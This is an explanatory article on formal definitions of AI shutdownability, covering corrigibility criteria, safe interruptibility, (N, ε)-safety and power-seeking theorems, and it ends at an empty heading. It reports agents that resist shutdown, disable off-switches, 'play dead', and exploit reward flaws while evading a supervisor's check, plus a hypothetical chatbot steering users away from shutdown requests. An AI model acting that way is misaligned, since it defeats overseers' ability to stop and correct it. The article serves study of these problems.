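# Formal definitions of an AI system's shutdownability: what it would do if asked to stop, and which histories occur

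## What is shutdownability, and what are the two ways to define it?

An AI system is shutdownable if humans can stop it when they choose to. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal) "shutdownable" if and only if it shuts down when people want it to. Simple programs are shutdownable by default. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly does not know that people could switch it off, and it has no way to prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what they want. An agent that knows about its off-switch and can act on that knowledge might disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats to its operators. Many goals would give it a reason to do so, because an agent that is still running usually has a better chance of reaching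 its goal.

Researchers have written several formal definitions of shutdownability. The definitions differ mainly in whether they depend on what the system would do if somebody requested shutdown or on which runs of the system actually occur.

### The informal criteria

Most of this work starts from a list by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they require at least the following of it:

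1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, and so it creates other agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

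Soares and colleagues thought it unsatisfactory to try to get all this by penalizing the agent for deception, blocking the button, and so on. An agent that already has a reason to deceive would then also have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They wanted a system that has no reason to deceive.

They studied shutdown as a case of corrigibility simple enough to analyse. In their three-step model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. They listed five requirements for the agent's utility function, the numerical score whose average the agent maximises, and reported that they knew of no function that met all five.

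Shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility, which also requires the agent to repair its shutdown button and accept changes to its design. Even this narrower idea has rival definitions in work on "the shutdown problem". Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a request of any form and requires shutdown only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing requests, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that alarmed its operators into stopping it would therefore fail Thornley's definition but could pass Thorstad's.

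### Why a formal definition is wanted

One reason to define shutdownability formally is to compare agent designs. By 2023 researchers had proposed several designs meant to accept shutdown, but Carey and Everitt (2023) argued in *Human Control* that the field still lacked a general framework for studying them, a formal definition of the goal, a rigorous account of why the goal matters, and an algorithm that achieves it. Without a common definition, it was hard to tell whether one design met the goal better than another or met a different goal.

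A formal definition also lets researchers prove whether a design meets it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, draws a parallel with research on fairness. Early definitions of a fair decision system concerned only the statistics of its decisions. Later definitions concerned whether a sensitive attribute such as race causes the decision, and researchers could then design algorithms to satisfy them. A specification of controllability could help designers in the same way, and would let theorists ask whether any system could meet it in a plausible environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the criteria of Soares and colleagues as a definition and proves that a particular design meets it exactly in a one-round game. Over longer horizons, it proves that the probability of the design violating the definition is bounded, provided that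 the errors in learning and planning are small.

The third use is in testing, where a compliance rate means little until the tester has decided which replies count as compliance and which messages count as requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at a chosen point, inserts a shutdown request and records how a language model responds. Replies that refuse, postpone shutdown or carry on with the task all count as non-compliance. Someone who cared only about whether the system eventually stops might score postponement differently. The researchers also planted shutdown messages in data files and query results that the agent read during its task. Stopping in response to these counted as a failure, and Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32.

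Another reason the informal list is hard to test is that its second criterion forbids *attempts* to manipulate, and whether something is an attempt depends on intention. Carey and Everitt therefore state their own definition in terms of behaviour and its consequences, which a tester can examine without access to the agent's internals.

### Policies, histories and Markov decision processes

The formal definitions share a small vocabulary. A **policy**, written π, is the rule that fixes what the agent does given what it has observed. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), write it as

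π(aₜ | h₍<t₎),

the probability that the agent takes action aₜ after everything that has happened before time t. What has happened so far is the **history**,

h₍<t₎ = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁,

an alternating sequence of the agent's actions a and its observations o. Followed to the end of the run, and with the human's requests included, the sequence becomes a complete history, which other authors call a trajectory. A policy prescribes an action after every possible history, including histories that the policy itself will never bring about. Two agents can thus behave identically in every run that occurs and still have different policies.

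Many papers simplify the setting to a **Markov decision process**. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, describe one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards for doing so and a discount factor that determines how much later rewards count. The simplification lies in the rule for what comes next:

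P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. The process, a policy and a starting state together determine the probability of every history. The model represents shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave.

The model assumes a fixed policy, finitely many states and an environment that the agent can fully observe. Gunter and colleagues consider these limits tolerable. For example, a system that keeps learning fits the model if the state includes the contents of its memory.

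### Conditioning on a request and intervening to make one

The probabilities of histories say what happens and how often. They do not by themselves say what would happen if someone changed one of the variables from outside. A **structural causal model** supplies the missing information by giving each variable V a formula,

V = f_V(Pa_V, E_V),

where Pa_V stands for the variables that directly influence V and E_V for chance factors from outside the model. An intervention, written do(V = v), deletes the formula for V, puts the constant v in its place and leaves every other formula alone.

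Carey and Everitt describe shutdown in this language. The agent makes a first decision, D₁. The human then makes a request, H, where H=0 means "shut down". The agent then makes a second decision, D₂. The variable S indicates whether the system has shut down, where S=0 means that the agent and any subagents have stopped. The human's utility, U, depends on the outcome.

The decision D₂ is separate from the outcome S because an agent may decide to obey and still fail to stop, for instance if its first decision started other agents. A human can also bring about S=0 by pulling the plug, whatever the agent decides. The running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Such a chatbot could shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the person does.

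The definitions depend on the difference between learning that a variable has some value (conditioning) and making it have that value (intervening). Carey illustrates the difference with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on and the grass healthy with probability 0.45, the sprinkler is off and the grass unhealthy with probability 0.45, and each of the other two combinations has probability 0.05. A passer-by who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. A gardener who transplants healthy grass onto the spot learns nothing about the sprinkler, because the grass has no effect on whether the sprinkler is on, so the gardener's probability stays at 0.5.

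For a shutdown request, conditioning gives

P(S=0 | H=0) = P(S=0, H=0) / P(H=0),

the share of runs with a request in which the system stops. If no run contains a request, the denominator is zero and the expression has no value. Intervening gives

P(S=0 | do(H=0)),

the probability that the system stops if the request is set to "shut down", whatever would otherwise have determined it. This quantity has a value even when no request would ever have come.

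The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework Carey uses, would call this last question "interventional". He reserves "counterfactual" for questions that start from what did happen and ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether this healthy lawn would still be healthy had the sprinkler been off. Critics object that experiments cannot answer many of these counterfactual questions without assumptions that no experiment could check. The objection does not apply to the probability that a system stops under do(H=0), which an experimenter can estimate by issuing requests. Papers on shutdown often use "counterfactual" for both kinds of question, and this looser sense is the useful one for sorting definitions.

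A **counterfactual account** defines shutdownability by what would happen under an intervention on the human's request, her wishes or the shutdown event. A **history-based account** defines it by which histories occur under the agent's policy, or how probable they are.

Two conditions from Carey and Everitt show how similar the two kinds of definition can look. Obedience, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, requires that the system shuts down if a request is made. On-distribution obedience, P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, requires that no history that occurs contains an ignored request. Some definitions combine the two approaches. For example, Carey and Everitt's "shutdown instructability" requires obedience under an intervention, and also requires that the human asks for shutdown when she should in every situation she actually meets.

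### An illustration with four policies

A small invented case makes the definitions easier to compare. Its numbers describe no real system.

An agent takes on a task for a human. With probability 0.2 the task is harmful, and the human's utility is −10 if the agent continues to the end. With probability 0.8 the task is good, and continuing is worth +1. Shutdown is worth 0 in either case.

The agent first decides whether to show its work. If it does, the human can tell what kind of task it is, and she requests shutdown (H=0) if the task is harmful and makes no request (H=1) otherwise. If the agent hides its work, she trusts it and never requests shutdown (H=1). The agent then either continues (S=1) or shuts down (S=0). It can also quit before starting, in which case she has nothing to react to and makes no request (H=1).

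Each of the four policies below produces two histories, one for each kind of task.

| Policy | History | Probability | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and obey | good task, work shown, no request, agent continues | 0.8 | +1 |
| | harmful task, work shown, request, agent shuts down | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hide and ignore any request | good task, work hidden, no request, agent continues | 0.8 | +1 |
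| | harmful task, work hidden, no request, agent continues | 0.2 | −10 |
| Hide and obey any request | good task, work hidden, no request, agent continues | 0.8 | +1 |
| | harmful task, work hidden, no request, agent continues | 0.2 | −10 |
| Quit at once | good task, no request, agent shuts down | 0.8 | 0 |
| | harmful task, no request, agent shuts down | 0.2 | 0 |

On average the human gets 0.8 from the agent that shows its work and obeys, 0 from the agent that quits, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 from either agent that hides its work.

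Under "show and obey", conditioning and intervening give different probabilities, as they did in the lawn example. An observer who learns that the human asked for shutdown can infer that the task was harmful, so P(harmful | H=0) = 1. If an experimenter forces the request, it no longer depends on the human's judgement, so P(harmful | do(H=0)) remains 0.2, and four in five forced requests would interrupt good work.

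The two hiding policies generate the same histories with the same probabilities, so nobody could distinguish them using logs of their ordinary runs, however long. P(S=0 | H=0) is undefined for both because neither ever receives a request. They differ only in how they would respond to one, and that difference matters under only one of the two definitions.

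## Is it enough that the system eventually shuts down?

The simplest history-based definition depends only on whether a system's runs end in shutdown and how soon, regardless of whether a human asked it to stop. Gunter and colleagues developed this idea to study whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so when its surroundings change slightly.

### Reaching a safe state

The designer chooses a set of "safe" states, S_safe, that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. A policy satisfies the basic version of the definition if, from any starting state, it reaches S_safe with probability 1 in a finite number of steps.

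*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models an agent's end as a "death-state", which has no exit and gives the agent the same observation and reward at every later step, whatever it does. The paper proves two theorems about an idealised agent that knows its environment, maximises expected reward and values death at 0. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Lowering every reward by the same constant normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but here it can turn an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it.

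An agent of the second kind meets Gunter and colleagues' definition, but they remark that it would be of little use because it would quit instead of working. They wanted to cover agents that work first and stop later, so their full definition limits how long an agent can take to stop.

Write V^π(s) for the discounted reward that policy π can expect from state s, and V*(s) for the most that any policy can expect. A policy is **ε-optimal** if

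V^π(s) > V*(s) − ε for every state s.

Let T be the number of steps before the agent enters S_safe. A process is **(N, ε)-safe** if

E^π[T] ≤ N for every ε-optimal policy π and every starting state.

The property is defined for a process and its rewards, so it covers every agent that is good enough at collecting those rewards, whatever its design.

An invented task shows how N depends on ε. At each step the agent can finish, which pays 1 and shuts it down, or wait, which pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, so the best policy finishes at once and gets 1. An agent that finishes with probability q at each step takes 1/q steps on average and has an expected reward of q/(0.1 + 0.9q). To come within 0.1 of the best, q must exceed 9/19, which means fewer than 2.2 steps on average. To come within 0.5, q need only exceed 1/11, which means fewer than 11 steps on average, so the task is (11, 0.5)-safe.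 With ε = 1, every policy with any chance of finishing qualifies, however slow, so no N is large enough.

Now suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.2 per step. An agent that waits forever receives a total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, twice what it gets by finishing immediately. The best policy therefore never shuts down, and the task is not safe for any N and ε.

### What counts as having shut down

The answer depends on which states the designer puts into S_safe. Gunter and colleagues allow states in which the agent has switched itself off, has handed control to humans for the rest of the run, or has taken some other irreversible action. The designer can add conditions, for example that the agent stopped within five minutes of deployment or that it created no remote subagents, though Gunter and colleagues concede that subagents may be hard to quantify. Such conditions make the model larger, because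 a single "off" state is no longer enough. The model must also include a clock and a record of any other agents still running.

Pulling the plug is enough for a simple machine, but Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a more advanced system directly may be dangerous, as when it controls an electricity network, or ineffective, as when it has outsourced its work to other agents. They argue that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. To do this, a system that controls an electricity network may have to keep the network running until somebody else can take over. Until then, it will look like a system that is ignoring the request, and a test that counts every delay as a refusal would fail it.

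Gunter and colleagues' definition can also cover some of the human's interests if the safe states are chosen strictly. They suggest counting only harmless endings as safe, which can add something like Carey and Everitt's "caution" requirement that shutting the system down does no harm. The definition still doesn't depend on whether the human asked the system to stop.

### Small changes in the environment

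Gunter and colleagues judge whether two processes are nearly the same using the **bisimulation distance**, which other researchers had developed for comparing Markov decision processes. Two states are close if, whatever action the agent takes, they give similar rewards and lead with similar probabilities to states that are themselves close. Because this definition is recursive, a difference many steps later still counts, but it counts less the later it occurs. The distance between two whole processes is the largest distance from any state in either process to the nearest state in the other.

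The stability theorem applies to any process M that is (N, ε)-safe. For each such M, there is some δ between 0 and 1 such that every process M′ within δ of M is (N+1, ε/2)-safe, provided that the safe states of M′ are isolated, meaning that no other state of M′ lies within √δ of them.

The proof matches policies in M′ with policies in M. A policy within ε/2 of the best in M′ corresponds to one within ε of the best in M, because the same behaviour has similar value in nearby processes. The two policies also have very similar transition probabilities, and for a small enough δ the difference adds at most one step to the expected time. For the invented task in which waiting earns no reward, (11, 0.5)-safety becomes (12, 0.25)-safety. The extra step and the halved ε are chosen for convenience, and a smaller δ can make both the increase in time and the reduction in ε as small as one likes.

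### Playing dead

The theorem is false without isolated safe states. Gunter and colleagues' counterexample starts from a safe process with a single terminal state, where the reward is 0. They add a new state, which they call "playing dead", and redirect to it every transition that used to enter the terminal state. In the new state, one action gives a tiny reward δ. It keeps the agent there with probability 1 − δ and, with probability δ, returns it to a state from which it can get more reward. Every other action gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is.

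The new state is almost indistinguishable from the terminal state. For rewards between 0 and 1, the distance between them is at most

δ / (1 − γ + γδ),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and δ is one in a million, the distance is about 0.0001, and an agent that keeps taking the first action stays for a million steps on average before it gets out. A smaller δ makes the change in the process as small as one likes. Yet no near-optimal policy in the changed process ever reaches the terminal state. Someone watching an optimal agent would see it follow the same path as before and then go quiet, and might wait a very long time to see it start again. Gunter and colleagues liken this to behaviour that researchers have observed in digital organisms during evolution experiments.

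The construction redirects every route to the terminal state to the look-alike, so no policy could reach the terminal state. The agent is therefore not avoiding an off-state that it could have entered. It only takes the action that can lead out of the look-alike again. A definition that counts only whether runs reach S_safe does not distinguish an agent that evades shutdown from one whose environment has no way to shut it down.

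### Fixed policies such as language models

Nobody expects to show that a language model is near-optimal for a known reward function, so Gunter and colleagues prove a second result for such systems that does not involve rewards. The state consists of the model's embedding of its input (the list of numbers the model uses to represent the text internally) and facts about the world that the model cannot see. The actions are the tokens, or word fragments, that the model can produce, and the policy is the model itself. Safety is now the probability that the system eventually reaches S_safe from a given mix of starting states. This probability need not equal 1, because a language model gives nearly every output some small probability.

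They prove that this probability cannot drop suddenly. If the inputs and the environment change by a sufficiently small amount x, it falls by less than Bx, where

B = 1/(1−λ) × (1 + 1/(1−λ)) × |S_safe|.

Here |S_safe| is the number of safe states, and λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. λ is close to 1 if the system tends to run for a long time before it shuts down. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, B is 110. With λ = 0.999, B is about a million, and x would have to be around 0.00000001 to guarantee a loss of less than one percentage point. Keeping x this small is even harder because x is measured by multiplying any shift in the embeddings by the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

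Gunter and colleagues accept that the bound may be too weak to allow more than small changes. They also expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. A model that can better distinguish tests from real use will represent the two kinds of input differently, which increases x. Developers could at least measure how far apart the representations have moved.

### How much eventual shutdown guarantees

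The main weakness of the definition is that a small change to a process can suddenly raise the probability of eventual shutdown, though it cannot suddenly lower it. Giving every step of any process a 1/N chance of moving the agent into a safe state makes the expected time to shutdown at most N under every policy, even if the agent would never have stopped in the original process. When N is large, this change is tiny, yet the modified process satisfies the definition.

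Suppose that N is 1000 and that these random stops are the only ones. The share of runs that continue past step 1000 is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and about 5 per cent continue past step 3000. Only 1 per cent stop within the first ten steps. The stops also come at random, so they bear no relation to whether anybody wants the system to stop. Gunter and colleagues give the general form of this example themselves and say that such a small chance of shutdown is not generally considered an adequate solution.

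Temporary resistance passes as well. An agent could disable its off-switch at step 10, ignore every request for the next 900 steps, and shut down at step 950 because it had finished. With N = 1000, that agent passes. All four policies in the earlier illustration also pass if the machine switches off when its task is over, because every run then ends in shutdown. This includes the runs of the agent that hides its work and ignores any request. Requiring obedience would rule out that agent. Admitting only harmless endings to S_safe would too, but it would also rule out the agent that hides its work and would have obeyed.

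The definition can be too strict as well as too lenient. An assistant that shuts down whenever someone asks will keep running if nobody does. It then fails the definition because it never reaches a safe state, unless the designer counts something other than shutdown as safe. Eventual shutdown is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for humans to be able to stop a system when they choose.

Gunter and colleagues list further practical limits. The changes that their first theorem permits may be much smaller than any real difference between testing and deployment. Requiring shutdown with probability 1 is too strong for systems that have some chance of producing any possible output. Computing the bisimulation distance is also slow, since the worst-case time for two processes of equal size grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states. They present the work as a way to extend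 good behaviour from one setting to another, starting from an agent already known to be safe in the first, perhaps by accident. They suggest that later work might prove similar results for stronger conditions such as shutdown instructability.

### Avoiding shutdown in an unfamiliar situation

The stability theorems do not apply when the new setting is very different from the old one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied an extreme case, in which an agent enters a state that it never met in training and can reach no state that it did meet. One action leads to a terminal state and shuts the agent down. The agent avoids shutdown, in their sense, if it takes any other action. No human makes a request, so this too is a matter of which path the agent follows. (Thorstad objects to the absence of requests from histories in a different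 model, Thornley's.)

In the model, the agent's learned goal is a reward function, which gives each state a value. Training narrows the possible goals to those that are "training-compatible", meaning that the trained agent's actions in the training states are the best ones according to that goal. Several goals are usually compatible with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the training, and when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

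Krakovna and Kramar then show that for each compatible goal that favours shutdown there are others that do not. The argument goes as follows.

1. Pick a recurrent state, meaning one to which some policy is certain to return again and again. If the discount factor is high enough, repeated visits to it are worth more than one visit. Say they are worth four.
2. Take a goal that gives the terminal state a value of 1 and the recurrent state 0.2, with nothing better on offer. Shutdown is worth 1 and the recurrent state 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent shuts down.
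3. Swap the two values. Shutdown is now worth 0.2 and the recurrent state 4, so the agent avoids shutdown.
4. Neither state appeared in training, so the swap makes no difference to the agent's behaviour there. The new goal is as compatible with the training as the old one.

With n suitable recurrent states there are n such swaps, and each gives a different goal. A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then implies that, among the compatible goals, at least n favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours shutdown. With nine recurrent states, at least nine tenths of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. If all compatible goals are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

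This result depends partly on how the model scores shutdown. The agent collects the terminal state's reward once but can collect a recurrent state's reward many times. If it instead collected the shutdown reward at every later step, as in the death-state of Martin and colleagues, it could not visit any other state more often, and the swap would no longer be sure to change its choice. The model also assumes that rewards are never negative, and the theorems of Martin and colleagues show how much can depend on that. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor, a finite number of states and actions, a complete break between training and the new situation, and that the agent learns a goal at all.

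Thorstad also disputes the theorem's assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. She could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. She has never been in this position before, but the number of bad options hardly lowers the chance that she will walk away, because she has learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, and that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar states may well honour them in new ones. He concludes that the assumption is implausible and that the theorem adds no significant evidence that it is hard to build agents that would accept shutdown in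 a catastrophe. He grants, however, that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests.

The objection is strong, because nothing else supports the step from a share of goals to a probability. CoinRun itself is evidence against a uniform draw, since the wrong goal the agent learned was a simple and general one that fitted its training, not an arbitrary assignment of values to unfamiliar states. CoinRun also makes the snake example less reassuring, because it shows that an agent that generalises from its training can still generalise wrongly. Whether an agent would do so with shutdown depends on what it learned about shutdown, which the counting argument does not settle.

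Similar doubts apply to other theorems in this family. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results which need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. According to the paper, such results should still predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that none of the leading defences of the claim that power is widely useful establishes a version strong enough to support the case that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence.

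## Does being interrupted change what a learning system learns?

A system whose runs all end in shutdown may still learn to avoid the people who would stop it early. Orseau and Armstrong wrote their definition to address this problem. In their example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for going out from 1 to 0.5, and a robot that learns from its rewards comes to prefer staying indoors because it treats the human's interventions as part of the job. The designers didn't want this change, since the outdoor job still matters more to them.

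### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to leave the agent's observations alone and override its actions. During an interruption the agent follows a different policy, and its record looks as if it had chosen to do so. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The **initiation function** I(h₍<t₎) takes the whole history so far and gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start. It may respond to an operator's remote control, or to a sensor that detects a cliff edge.
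- The number **θₜ**, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect at time t.
- The **interruption policy** π^INT supplies the agent's actions meanwhile, for example by stopping all motion.

The operator INT^θ turns any policy π into an interruptible one:

INT^θ(π)(aₜ | h₍<t₎) = θₜ I(h₍<t₎) π^INT(aₜ | h₍<t₎) + (1 − θₜ I(h₍<t₎)) π(aₜ | h₍<t₎).

If I = 1 and θₜ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy otherwise. θ sets how reliably the agent follows the interruption policy after humans press the button, not how often they press it, so it is part of the agent's design.

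The button is designed to fail sometimes because the agent must keep trying every action in every state to learn what each is worth. If presses always worked, a human who always pressed in a certain state would prevent the agent from ever trying its own actions there. But θ, the probability that a press works, must also tend to 1, or the button would stay unreliable forever. The schedule θₜ = 1 − c′/log t meets both needs. With c′ = 1, about one press in seven fails at step 1,000 and one in fourteen at step 1,000,000. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows the agent's exploration. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

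### Optimal for a world without interruptions

Let π^µ be the best policy for the environment µ when nobody interrupts. Write V(π′; h₍<t₎) for the discounted reward that a policy π′ can expect after the history h₍<t₎, again with no further interruptions. A policy π is **safely interruptible** if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ tending to 1 such that

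V(π^µ; h₍<t₎) − V(π; h₍<t₎) → 0 with probability 1,

where the histories come from the interrupted agent, INT^θ(π). A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time tends to zero.

The agent thus learns from a history with many interruptions, and the definition compares what it has learned with the best behaviour if there were no more interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained in its summary of the work that the agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, however often it has been interrupted before.

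This benchmark is hypothetical, because it uses the values the agent would get if interruptions stopped, which may never happen. The histories are those that actually occur under interruption, as in a history-based account, so the definition mixes the two families. It also removes all later shutdown requests, whereas a definition of obedience forces one, and it depends on how well the agent then does its job.

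### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning from rewards. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step Q-learning adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses the same rule but replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

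Orseau and Armstrong's example has two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives none. Humans interrupt the agent only in s₂, by forcing it to take b. Without interruptions, always taking a has a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in s₁ with b has a value of 1.8.

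Suppose the agent starts with the right estimates for the uninterrupted task. These are Q(s₁, a) = 2, Q(s₁, b) = 1.9, Q(s₂, a) = 2 and Q(s₂, b) = 1. It takes a in s₁, arrives in s₂, and a human interrupts. With α = 0.1, the new estimate of Q(s₁, a) is

- under Q-learning, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2;
- under Sarsa, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95.

Q-learning updates its estimate using the value of the best action in s₂, whatever the agent did there, so the interruption doesn't change the estimate. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent was forced to take. After three such interruptions in a row, with the other estimates fixed, Sarsa's estimate falls to about 1.86. This is below the 1.9 for b, so the agent now prefers to stay in s₁.

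Uninterrupted visits to s₂ raise the estimate again, but not enough. Once θ is at least 0.5, always trying to take a is worth less than 1.75 with interruptions included, while staying put is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore settles on staying put, where it is never interrupted, and the value of its policy remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum.

Orseau and Armstrong's repair, Safe-Sarsa, changes one term of the update by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption imposed. In s₂ that policy almost always picks a, so the estimate stays at 2. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite Markov decision process in which the agent can reach any state from any other. They also assume that the agent explores enough to try every action in every state infinitely often.

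### An ideal agent

Real environments rarely meet those assumptions. Some writers had also argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong describe an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. The agent searches a list of all such environments for the first that fits its history, then follows the best policy for that one. It occasionally explores at random, for periods that grow longer over time.

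Lattimore and Hutter's original agent explored so rarely that θₜ would have had to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t). Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often and proved that it is then safely interruptible in the weaker, averaged sense, with θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). Interruptions can repeatedly force the agent to follow a poor policy without teaching it to prevent them.

### Which algorithms adapt to an override

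*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests the idea in a small grid, where an agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. On the way it must enter a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the interruptions. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if no interruption comes, and the detour takes 12 and scores 38. Counting interruptions, the direct route averages about (42 − 100)/2 = −29, well below 38, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

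Leike and colleagues trained two agents on it. A2C, which learns only from its current policy's behaviour, learned to disable the interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but it passed only after a small code change made it learn from the action it performed rather than the one it had proposed. Without that change, it would have treated the interruptions as part of the world and learned that moving left from that tile often fails, so safe interruptibility can depend on which action an engineer chooses to log.

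Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about the best one ("off-policy"). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is the wrong distinction. They generalised the interruption scheme by adding a function to a Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s), that gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent interruptions, safety filters and damaged motors. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent before letting it act.

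In this model, Q-learning and "Virtual Sarsa", an on-policy algorithm with the same repair as Safe-Sarsa, both converge to the policy that would be best without any modification. "Empirical Sarsa", which learns from the actions carried out, accounts for later modifications but not for modification of its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, adapt to every kind of modification.

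One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments distinguishes the four algorithms. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in each it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy and aborts the run, with a penalty of 3, if the policy exploits the flaw. They ran the experiment 100 times and got the same result every time. The table also includes their results on the off-switch grid and on a grid where whisky gives a small bonus but makes the agent's later moves mostly random.

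| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | picks the real task, tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | picks the real task, tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | picks the simulation, which has no supervisor, and exploits it | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | works honestly in the simulation, exploits the real task | yes | no |

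Evolution strategies scored highest, by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring algorithms are arguably preferable, because their failures make the faulty reward obvious. But the whisky column shows that an algorithm that learns nothing from overrides also learns nothing from damage to itself, unless the designer makes the damage count as part of the environment.

These results imply that policy-gradient methods, which include A2C and which developers also use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification, as Leike and colleagues say. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all of these methods can easily be fixed.

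In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) later ran the off-switch test on four language models without training them on it. The models received the grid as text, with no explanation of its rules. The safety score counts reward only in episodes without an interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the 42 that the direct route earns, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.92. Since episodes lasted at most 50 steps, a score this low mainly means the model seldom reached the goal. Neither score is evidence about safe interruptibility, which concerns what an agent learns from many interruptions.

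### Several learners at once

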